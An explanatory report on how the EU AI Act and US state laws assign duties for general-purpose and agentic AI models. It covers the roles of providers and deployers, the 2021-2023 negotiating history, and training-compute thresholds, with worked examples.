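# How regulators set obligations for general-purpose and agentic AI models

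## Models, systems, agents and the parts of a legal obligation

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many tasks competently, and companies can build them into many products. Early AI laws attached duties to particular uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. Since 2023 lawmakers have added duties for the underlying models and the companies that build them. In 2026 they began to work out what the same laws require of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

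The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest of these laws. The European Commission calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide in its overview *AI Act*. The US state frontier laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, are narrower and apply to frontier developers, the companies that train models using more than a set amount of computation.

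Suppose a developer trains a large language model and sells access to it over the internet. An unrelated software firm builds a recruitment assistant on that model. A hotel chain with two hundred vacancies subscribes to the assistant to handle applications.

### Model, system and agent

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture that arranges them. It turns an input, such as the text of a CV, into an output, such as a summary, but runs only when other software gives it an input. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The recruitment assistant is a system because the software firm has combined the developer's model with an upload page, written instructions and a connection to the hotel chain's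 applicant records.

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems in much the same way. Under recital 97, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, a model is an essential component of a system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system itself. The rules for general-purpose models still apply once a model is built into a system, so the developer keeps its duties when it sells to the software firm.

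The boundary between models and systems is less clear in practice. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" on its own. Sun and colleagues reviewed academic papers and regulatory and standards documents, and counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 of models. The boundary matters because it can determine who is responsible for a fault. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the system had led the model to produce the material.

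Other faults are harder to locate. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the way OpenAI had collected and processed personal data for training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the model, where a remedy aimed at the service could not remove it. The hotel chain could face the same problem. If the assistant marks down older applicants because of an instruction the software firm wrote, the firm can delete the instruction, but if the model learned to do this in training, the firm may not be able to find the cause, let alone remove it.

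An agent is a system that plans and takes a series of actions using outside tools, with little human approval between steps. A simple version of the recruitment assistant reads a CV and displays a score. An agentic version receives a goal, such as filling a night porter's job by June, and works out the steps. It searches the applicant records, ranks the candidates, questions some of them by chat, books interviews in the managers' calendars and sends rejections by email. If a candidate does not reply, it contacts them again.

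Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list the properties that set such a system apart:

- it breaks a goal into sub-tasks and orders them;
- it calls on outside software;
- it carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one;
- it changes things outside itself;
- it adjusts its plan to the results.

One account treats the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. An agent's autonomy comes in degrees. For example, a hotel chain using an agent to send emails might have to confirm anything from every email to none.

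The term "agent" has no legal definition in the EU. The European Commission's answers to common questions about the AI Act say that people use the term loosely, but that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will itself be an AI system, so the rules for both apply. How those rules classify particular agents came under discussion in 2026. The related phrase "agentic AI" often means something larger. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article about work by an OECD expert group, uses it for systems in which several agents coordinate and pursue complex objectives over extended periods.

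### Provider, downstream provider and deployer

A company's duties under the Act depend on its role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The developer is therefore the provider of a model, and the software firm is the provider of a system.

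The software firm is also a downstream provider, because its system integrates a model. The legal definition also covers a company that builds on its own model, but the term is most useful when the model comes from another company, because only then do two companies have to share information. The hotel chain is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and in its own work. A person who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer.

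One company can hold several roles. If the hotel chain wrote its own assistant and used it in-house, it would be both provider and deployer, because supplying a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service.

Much of the Act depends on the moment a model or system is placed on the market, which is when a provider first makes it available in the EU in the course of business. The amended text, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers established outside the EU on the same terms as those established in it.

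Lawmakers divide the duties mostly because no single company knows enough to be responsible for everything. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers better understand the setting and the uses. Some risks are easier to treat in the model. If the developer trains its model not to repeat sensitive training data, the firms that build on it don't each have to invent their own filter. But the developer cannot fully anticipate how the model will behave with a particular firm's calendar tool and a particular hotel chain's records. The division works only if companies share information along the chain, because the company that most needs a fact often doesn't have it.

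### The five parts of an obligation

Each obligation in these laws has five parts: a trigger, a party that must comply, a required action, evidence of that action, and an enforcer. Laws that look alike in summary often differ in only one or two of these parts.

The trigger can be an event, such as placing a model on the market, or a property of the model, such as the amount of computation used to train it. It can also be a use, such as recruitment, which is on the EU's list of sensitive uses. The software firm's assistant is a high-risk system because recruitment is its intended purpose, meaning the use that the firm itself states for it. The trigger also includes a start date, which is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk duties on recruitment tools.

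The carrier is the company in the role that the law names. The action is distinct from the evidence of it, because a firm can test its product carefully and keep no record, or keep extensive records of irrelevant tests. An authority that reviews the firm two years later sees mainly the records.

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, according to the recitals of the 2026 law that amended the Act (Council of the EU, 2026). With some exceptions, the AI Office also supervises a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and its underlying model. The software firm and the developer are unrelated companies, so a national authority supervises the firm. If the developer had sold its own recruitment assistant, the AI Office would normally have supervised both the model and the assistant.

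Each company in the example has at least one duty under the AI Act, and the contrast between these three gives an idea of the range:

| | Model developer | Software firm | Hotel chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Places a general-purpose model on the EU market | Places a recruitment system on the EU market | Uses an AI system in its work |
| Carrier | Provider of the model | Provider of the system | Deployer |
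| Action | Document the model; adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Manage risks, control data quality, allow for human oversight | Take measures to support the AI literacy of its staff |
| Evidence | Model documentation and the copyright policy | Logs, instructions for use, an entry in the EU database | No outside certificate needed |
| Enforcer | AI Office | National market surveillance authority | National market surveillance authority |

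The hotel chain's duty is light. The amended Act does not require a deployer to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of AI literacy, so an authority has little to measure compliance against. The software firm's duty is far heavier, and the firm must meet it before the product goes on sale.

### Which texts bind

A company that looks up its duties will find several kinds of official text, and they differ a good deal in force.

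The AI Act is a statute, so it is legally binding. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state. Its numbered recitals explain the articles and help courts interpret them, but create no duties. A later statute can change an earlier one. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the Act to postpone the duties for systems like the recruitment assistant by sixteen months. The Commission can also make binding amendments to certain parts of the Act, such as the list of high-risk uses, without a new statute.

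Guidelines explain how an authority interprets a statute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared on 18 July, about two weeks before the duties they explain began to apply. The Commission says they are not legally binding but contain the interpretation that will guide its enforcement. A company may interpret the Act differently, but it should then expect a dispute with its supervisor that only a court can settle with binding effect.

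A code of practice is voluntary. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose models with input from companies and others, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a tool that providers can sign and follow to show that they comply with their statutory duties. A provider that does not sign has the same duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. For example, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it complies on transparency and copyright.

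A technical standard is also voluntary, but it can carry more legal weight than a code. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, the standard counts as harmonised, and a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity. This means the authority must start by assuming that the company meets the duties the standard covers. An international standard without that citation gives no such presumption, even if many companies use it.

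Published accounts differ on whether the code of practice gives the same protection. According to recital 41 of the amending law, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity, whereas Gardhouse and colleagues write that compliance with the code does bring one. The recital is the better authority, and the article on models with systemic risk (the most capable general-purpose models) supports it. That article lets providers of these models rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published" but attaches the presumption only to the standard. The amending law also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the Union, and the recital gives the codes' limited effect as the reason.

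Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that most of the draft standards for high-risk systems had not reached public consultation. The amending law's recitals list the delay in standards among the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. A firm that wanted to prepare its recruitment assistant early had to work from the Act's articles, which require human oversight, for instance, but lack the technical detail that a standard would supply.

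The history of these laws since 2021 raises three questions. The oldest is why lawmakers who had set out to regulate uses such as hiring turned to the underlying models, and later to agents. The second is how the duties are designed: where the thresholds lie, which company in the supply chain is responsible for what, and how an authority can check compliance. The third, and the most pressing for a company that sells the same model in Europe, California and New York, is how much of its testing and paperwork for one law it can reuse for the others.

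## 2021 to 2023: Why rules on uses were extended to models

### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It had considered options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system, and it chose binding rules for high-risk systems with optional codes of conduct for the rest. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, this would minimize compliance costs, and most respondents to a public consultation preferred a risk-based framework to blanket regulation.

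The method came from product safety law, which classifies products by what they are for. A company selling credit-scoring software to banks would have gone through five steps:

1. **State the intended purpose.** This includes the context and conditions of use. Sales material counts as well as the manual, so the company could not disclaim credit scoring in the instructions while advertising to loan departments.
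2. **Compare the purpose with two lists.** One contained EU product laws, such as those on machinery, toys and medical devices. An AI system was high-risk if it served as a safety component of such a product and the product already needed an outside check. The other list, Annex III, contained sensitive uses such as credit scoring and the marking of exams.
3. **Meet the requirements.** These covered risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.
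4. **Check compliance before sale.** Most providers of Annex III systems would do this themselves, although remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces) needed an outside body.
5. **Monitor the product after sale.** The provider had to report serious incidents, and to correct, withdraw or recall a system that broke the rules.

The first step did not cover a language model with no single purpose, because its developer had no particular use to compare with the lists. The later steps would not have suited it either. Tests had to use measures and thresholds appropriate to the intended purpose, and did not need to go further than that purpose required. Training data had to suit the people on whom the system would be used, such as loan applicants for a credit-scoring system, but a general model has no equivalent group. The Commission could not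 have closed the gap by updating Annex III, because it could add uses only within eight areas fixed by the proposal.

Products built on such a model were still covered. A firm that built a credit scorer on one would have become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. The gap was in the duties of the model's developer. In recital 60, the Commission wrote that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate" with the providers of finished systems, but a recital creates no duty.

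### Whether to regulate uses or models

The case for regulating uses is that the same software can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. A model that summarises documents does little harm in a book club but could do a great deal in a loan department. The Commission's criteria for adding a use to Annex III were largely about the setting: how many people the system affects, how much they depend on the result, whether they can opt out, and how easily mistakes can be reversed. Nobody can find these facts by examining a model. The organisation using the system usually knows them best. Members of Parliament accepted this even as they argued for rules on models.

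Rules on uses are also easier to check. An inspector can compare a credit scorer's error rate with a figure set in advance, but it is much less clear what standard a general model should meet. In the recitals to its 2023 position, the European Parliament conceded that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still being developed (*Texts adopted*, 2023). If nobody knows how to verify that a duty has been met, companies may produce documents without making their models safer.

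Rules on uses also leave researchers freer. Under such rules, a university laboratory or a volunteer who publishes a model online has no obligations until somebody offers a product for a sensitive purpose. A rule on models applies to them earlier, and its fixed costs are the greatest burden for the smallest developers.

Rules on uses work less well when the fault lies in the model. According to Parliament's recitals, a single model can be reused in "countless" other systems. If a thousand firms build products on a model with a defect, each has to look for it by testing only its own application. A firm that finds the defect may be able to work around it, but only the developer can retrain the model, and a small customer has little power to make a large developer do so. Parliament cited customers' lack of control over the model, and the resulting imbalance of power, as reasons for placing duties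 on the developer.

A model that could give expert help with making a pathogen or breaking into computer networks would be dangerous even though no company lists either as a purpose. The 2021 proposal required providers to consider foreseeable misuse only for systems already listed as high-risk, and ordinary chat services were not on that list. Even careful deployers can do little about a capability they have never tested for.

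These arguments mostly concern different harms, so one can accept both. When a bank unfairly refuses a loan, most of the problem comes from the setting, so a rule on uses is a sensible response. For a defect that many products share, or for a dangerous capability, such a rule comes too late or does not apply. The harder question in 2023 was whether authorities could check compliance with duties on models well enough to justify the cost, and they had little experience to go on. The argument came up again in California in 2024, when the governor vetoed a bill on the largest models partly because its requirements did not depend on where companies would use them.

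### From an exemption to binding duties

The EU began debating general-purpose AI well before ChatGPT. In November 2021, Slovenia circulated a compromise text while it held the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. The text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), stated that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose and that selling or using one should not trigger any requirement of the Act. This turned the gap in the Commission's proposal into an explicit exemption.

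France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed this. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that governments discussed a French text on 17 May. The text defined these systems by tasks such as image and speech recognition, and included open-source software. At that stage, negotiators seem to have been thinking of components that other companies would build into products, rather than chatbots the public would use directly.

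Under the position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, the provider of a general-purpose system that might become part of a high-risk one would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, but the Council did not settle which ones. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explains that the Commission would decide later how to adapt the requirements, after a detailed impact assessment and through an implementing act (a secondary law that puts a statute into practice).

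Industry groups objected to both the rule and the delay. BusinessEurope, a European employers' federation, argued that broad regulation of general-purpose systems was inconsistent with a risk-based law. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected to leaving such a central question to the EU's administration. Bitkom's objection had merit, because a company could not have learned its main duties by reading the Act.

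OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, too late to affect the position the Council adopted six days later. Parliament was still working on its own version, so its members could respond. Within months they had moved the focus from general-purpose systems to the "foundation models" behind them, which are trained on broad data at scale and can be adapted to many tasks.

An early draft from April 2023, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), went furthest. It would have required model providers to involve independent experts in testing, notify national authorities of serious incidents, and run "know your business customer" checks. For these checks, model providers would have had to collect each downstream provider's name, address and identity document before granting access, and then sample how these customers used the model. The checks addressed a weakness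 of model regulation, which is that model providers don't know what others do with their models, but would have required them to monitor their customers.

The version that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 had no customer checks in its article on foundation models, and independent experts had become one suggested method among others. SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) gives the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. The new Article 28b applied before a foundation model reached the market, however the provider distributed it. The provider had to:

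- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and document the risks that remained;
- control the quality of its training data and examine it for bias;
- achieve "appropriate" levels of performance, predictability, interpretability and security, among other qualities;
- reduce energy use, once standards existed;
- give downstream providers the documentation they needed to comply;
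- register the model in an EU database.

Parliament added that these duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems. The Act still classified systems by use, and the duties for foundation models were separate. The law blog Inside Privacy called Parliament's article on foundation models perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts in *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* (2023).

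The think tank Open Future criticised Article 28b from the perspective of open-source developers. In *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* it counted six uses of the word "appropriate" in the article and called the duties too broad and too vague to comply with. It also objected that the same duties applied to a model used in products across Europe and to one merely posted in a public repository. Both criticisms seem fair. Interpretability, for example, means how well people can understand a model's workings, and there was no accepted measure of how much was enough.

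### The French, German and Italian paper

By autumn 2023, Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating a joint text in meetings known as trilogues. According to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, the negotiators had agreed on a tiered approach, with stricter controls for the most powerful models. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both young companies building such models, wanted lighter rules.

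Then Germany, France and Italy, three of the largest member states, withdrew their support. They pressed Spain, which held the Council presidency, to change course, and Parliament's officials walked out, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023). According to a Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), the disagreement threatened to derail the whole law.

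In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), France, Germany and Italy argued that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the risks lie in applications. They accepted rules for general-purpose systems, but for foundation models they opposed what they called untested norms and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

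The mandatory part was a model card, a short document describing a model. It would list the number of parameters, the intended use, the known limitations, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke the code. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct the problem, the EU could study the failures and set up a system of sanctions.

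The three governments also opposed any two-tier approach. They gave no reason in the paper, although Reuters reported that they wanted the commitments to bind small and large companies alike.

Their proposal had one clear advantage over Article 28b, because a developer would have known what to write on a model card. But it depended on companies to enforce it. A developer that tested its model, found a serious flaw and described it accurately on the card would have met the transparency requirement, and the proposal contained no binding duty to reduce the risk.

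### What each side gained

On 28 November the Spanish presidency circulated a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Spain noted that the Council and Parliament had targeted different parts of the supply chain but seemed to share concerns. It proposed "very limited obligations" for every general-purpose model and further duties for models with systemic risk. It would initially identify these higher-risk models by their training compute and number of business users. Providers could show compliance by following a code of practice.

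In 2021 the Commission had planned to leave enforcement of the Act to national authorities. Spain's draft kept this arrangement for AI systems, but Spain argued that rules on models needed more centralised supervision and proposed an AI Office inside the Commission.

Negotiators reached a political agreement on the night of 8 December 2023. It followed this structure, though many details changed. The 2021 definition of a provider covered those who develop an AI system. The final wording, in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, adds "or a general-purpose AI model".

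Parliament won its main demand, binding duties on model developers in the statute itself. It also secured the second tier, despite the three governments' objections. In exchange, it gave up most of Article 28b for ordinary models. Their providers have to supply documentation and respect copyright, but the Act doesn't require them to reach a given level of performance or interpretability, or to reduce foreseeable risks in general. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, a narrower category than the harms in Parliament's text.

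France, Germany and Italy got much of what they wanted in substance, although they lost on the principle. The documentation duty for most models resembles their model card, and Spain's draft included a note to mention model cards in a recital. Providers can use codes to comply with the binding rules, but codes do not replace those rules. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation duties, which also addressed part of Open Future's complaint. The Commission's power to fine model providers began a year after the duties did, which gave the governments something like their observation period.

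Industry groups got part of what they wanted. Lawmakers dropped the implementing act that Bitkom had opposed, so companies could find their main duties in the Act itself. But the Act now permanently included the rules on general-purpose AI that BusinessEurope had called contrary to a risk-based law.

The Commission kept its original scheme for systems almost intact and gained a new supervisory role. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that lawmakers added the model rules late in the negotiations, as a separate framework, so a single product can fall under both sets of rules.

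### One flaw in a bank, a school and a hospital

Suppose that a developer releases a general-purpose model in 2026 with a flaw in how it reads long documents. When a correction appears near the end, the model sometimes relies on the earlier, wrong figure. Three unrelated software firms build products on it:

- A bank's credit scorer uses an applicant's old salary and refuses the loan.
- A school's exam marker grades an answer that the pupil had crossed out and replaced.
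- A hospital's planning software gives a surgical robot a measurement that the surgeon had corrected.

All three products are high-risk. The European Commission lists credit scoring, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery among its examples of high-risk AI. The table compares the duties under the 2021 proposal with those under the final Act as amended in 2026.

| | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
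|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No binding duty | Keep the model's documentation current and tell the software firms about its capabilities and limitations; if the model has systemic risk, also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents |
| Three software firms | Correct, withdraw or recall their own products; inform national authorities of a risk | Much the same, from December 2027 for the bank and school products and August 2028 for the hospital product |
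| Bank, school and hospital | Monitor the product; if it presents a risk, stop using it and tell the software firm | Much the same, from the same dates |

If the bank's software firm had found the flaw first, under the 2021 text it could have withdrawn its credit scorer or added a check for corrected figures. But it could not have repaired the model, and the developer would have had no duty under the Act to help. It would also have had no duty to warn the firms behind the exam marker and the surgical software, which it might never have heard of. National authorities were also poorly placed to connect the faults, because the proposal gave banks' AI systems to financial supervisors and surgical robots to medical device authorities, so each would have seen a fault in only one product.

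Under the final Act, once the developer knows of the flaw, it must update its account of the model's limitations, and all three firms are entitled to that account. When the high-risk duties start to apply, each firm must also have a written agreement with the developer on the information and technical help the firm needs, an idea that comes from Parliament's 2023 text.

However, the Act does not clearly require the developer to repair the model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, an accurate description of the flaw may be enough. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must act if the flaw could cause serious, large-scale harm, and it is debatable whether misread corrections would qualify. The software firms may still have to rely on their contracts, or on the developer's wish to keep its customers, to get the model repaired.

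In December 2026 the model developer, which the 2021 proposal left out, already has duties under the Act, but the high-risk duties of the software firms, the bank, the school and the hospital have not yet begun because they were postponed. Until they begin, anyone harmed by one of these products has to rely on other laws, such as those on medical devices, data protection and consumer credit.

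## 2023 to 2025: Choosing which models are covered

The political agreement of December 2023 created extra duties for models with systemic risk, so lawmakers needed a way to identify them. There was no accepted test of how dangerous a model is, so negotiators used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The White House had also chosen training compute in October 2023, but set the threshold ten times as high.

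### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. Capabilities can't be tested until the model is trained, or users counted until it is released. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check the figure without learning trade secrets. They also argue that the measure is hard to cheat, since a developer that cuts compute to stay under a limit will generally get a weaker model.

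Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models with smaller errors tend to perform better on other tasks. The link with harm is weaker, because a small model trained on biological data might be dangerous even when a much larger model is not.

The third reason is cost. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A threshold at that level therefore excludes smaller developers without a separate exemption. This partly answered the worry that rules on models would burden universities and volunteers.

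Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as an initial filter. A threshold can determine which developers have to notify an authority and test their models, but the results of those tests should determine which safeguards are necessary. EU law mostly works this way.

### Calculating training compute

For a typical language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

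Suppose the model behind the recruitment assistant has 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. This is above the EU threshold of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed used. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and running at half that speed, would perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations in 84 days.

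The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method and accept an error of up to 30%. This makes no difference for the model in the example, but it could for a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, because the true figure might be 1.04 × 10^25.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. The Commission generally wants providers to count every operation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). If a provider uses a model to generate private training data, it counts the compute for all the samples, even those it discards. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the generation of publicly accessible data.

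No authority routinely measures any of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all three jurisdictions it compares rely on companies to report their own figures. The outside checks that Heim and Koessler describe are possible, but the thresholds don't currently depend on them.

### The EU's thresholds

The lower EU threshold separates general-purpose models from other models. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks, but gives no number. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The working paper for the guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding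 that the smaller models among its examples, which academic and non-profit groups had built for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

This test is only indicative. A model that transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, because it performs only one task. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

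The upper threshold is in the statute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. When negotiators chose this number, the best-known model was GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold.

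A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so the developer in the example would have to send its notification months before it had a finished model. A developer that expects to stay just below the threshold has to keep counting its compute, because any later training counts towards the same model.

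The provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission looks for evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission also advises providers to describe the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it is expected to use. Safeguards do not justify an exception, because the Commission believes a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If it accepts, they end on the day it informs the provider.

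Designation lets the Commission reach models below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the types of input and output;
- the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use;
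- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP. But the Commission can only designate general-purpose models, and its guidelines give a weather model trained with the same amount of compute as an example of one too narrow to count as general-purpose. The 2023 US order addressed biology more directly by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

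### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Suppose the software firm fine-tunes the developer's model on 10 billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements. If every such firm became the provider of a new model, thousands of small companies would have to document models they had barely changed. But if fine-tuning never made a firm a provider, a company could rebuild a model almost completely and leave the duties with the original developer.

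The Commission's answer is that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, a third of 3.6 × 10^25 is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The firm's fine-tuning takes:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

This is one five-hundredth of the limit, so the firm remains the provider of only its recruitment system. It would become the provider of a model only if it trained on more than 5 trillion tokens.

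If the firm does not know how much compute the developer used and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the firm would reach after training on about 1.4 trillion tokens. The firm can therefore face a stricter limit because the developer kept its compute secret.

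Above the limit, the firm would have to document only its own changes and new training data. But because the original model has systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified one does too. The firm would then have to notify the Commission and take on the risk duties. If the firm fine-tunes through the developer's online service, it is less clear who has modified the model. The Commission decides case by case, and control of the model's weights (its trained parameters) may be an important factor.

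The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently meet the test for this, and the test is "primarily forward-looking".

The rule can miss important modifications because a small amount of training can change a model a great deal. For example, a company could remove much of a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could still treat that company as a provider, because the one-third figure is indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that relied on the figure alone would not know this.

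### The 10^26 threshold in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which it called "dual-use foundation models". Their developers had to notify the government, report on how they protected the models' weights, and share the results of safety tests. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that "dual-use foundation model", the EU's "systemic risk" and the industry's "frontier model" are not synonyms, although all three are meant to describe the most advanced AI.

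President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26, xAI's Grok-3, came out the following month.

By then, state bills had also adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations, including California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Critics said the threshold would cover more and more ordinary models as computing became cheaper, so legislators limited the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million.

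California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps 10^26 as the threshold for a frontier developer but replaces the cost condition with one on revenue. A frontier developer counts as large, and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also combines the 10^26 threshold with one of $500 million in revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also places heavier duties on large frontier developers.

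| Law or proposal | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Generality; indicated by 10^23 FLOP and the type of output | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or designation | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models | Revoked |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs | Vetoed |
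| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Takes effect January 2027 |

Since 2023, then, the US number has stayed the same while the second condition has moved from the model's cost to the company's size.

### Revenue, users, capability and the company itself

Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue condition spares start-ups. But a developer's revenue is a weak indicator of the risk its models pose. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train one of the world's most capable models without counting as a large frontier developer under SB 53.

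The number of users indicates how many people a failure could affect. Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with compute to identify the most widely used models. User numbers cannot work as an early filter because nobody knows them before release, and a test based on them would miss a dangerous model that the developer uses only internally.

Tested capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, but a developer would have to run difficult, disputed tests to find out whether the law applied. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also points out that if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look.

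Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and many rules depend on the size of the institution. A drug, by contrast, stays the same after approval, so it makes sense to regulate it as a product.

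They give examples of risks that rules about individual models would miss. A developer might fail to protect an important algorithm from foreign spies, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also own two models that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as a highly capable agent with no specialist knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge.

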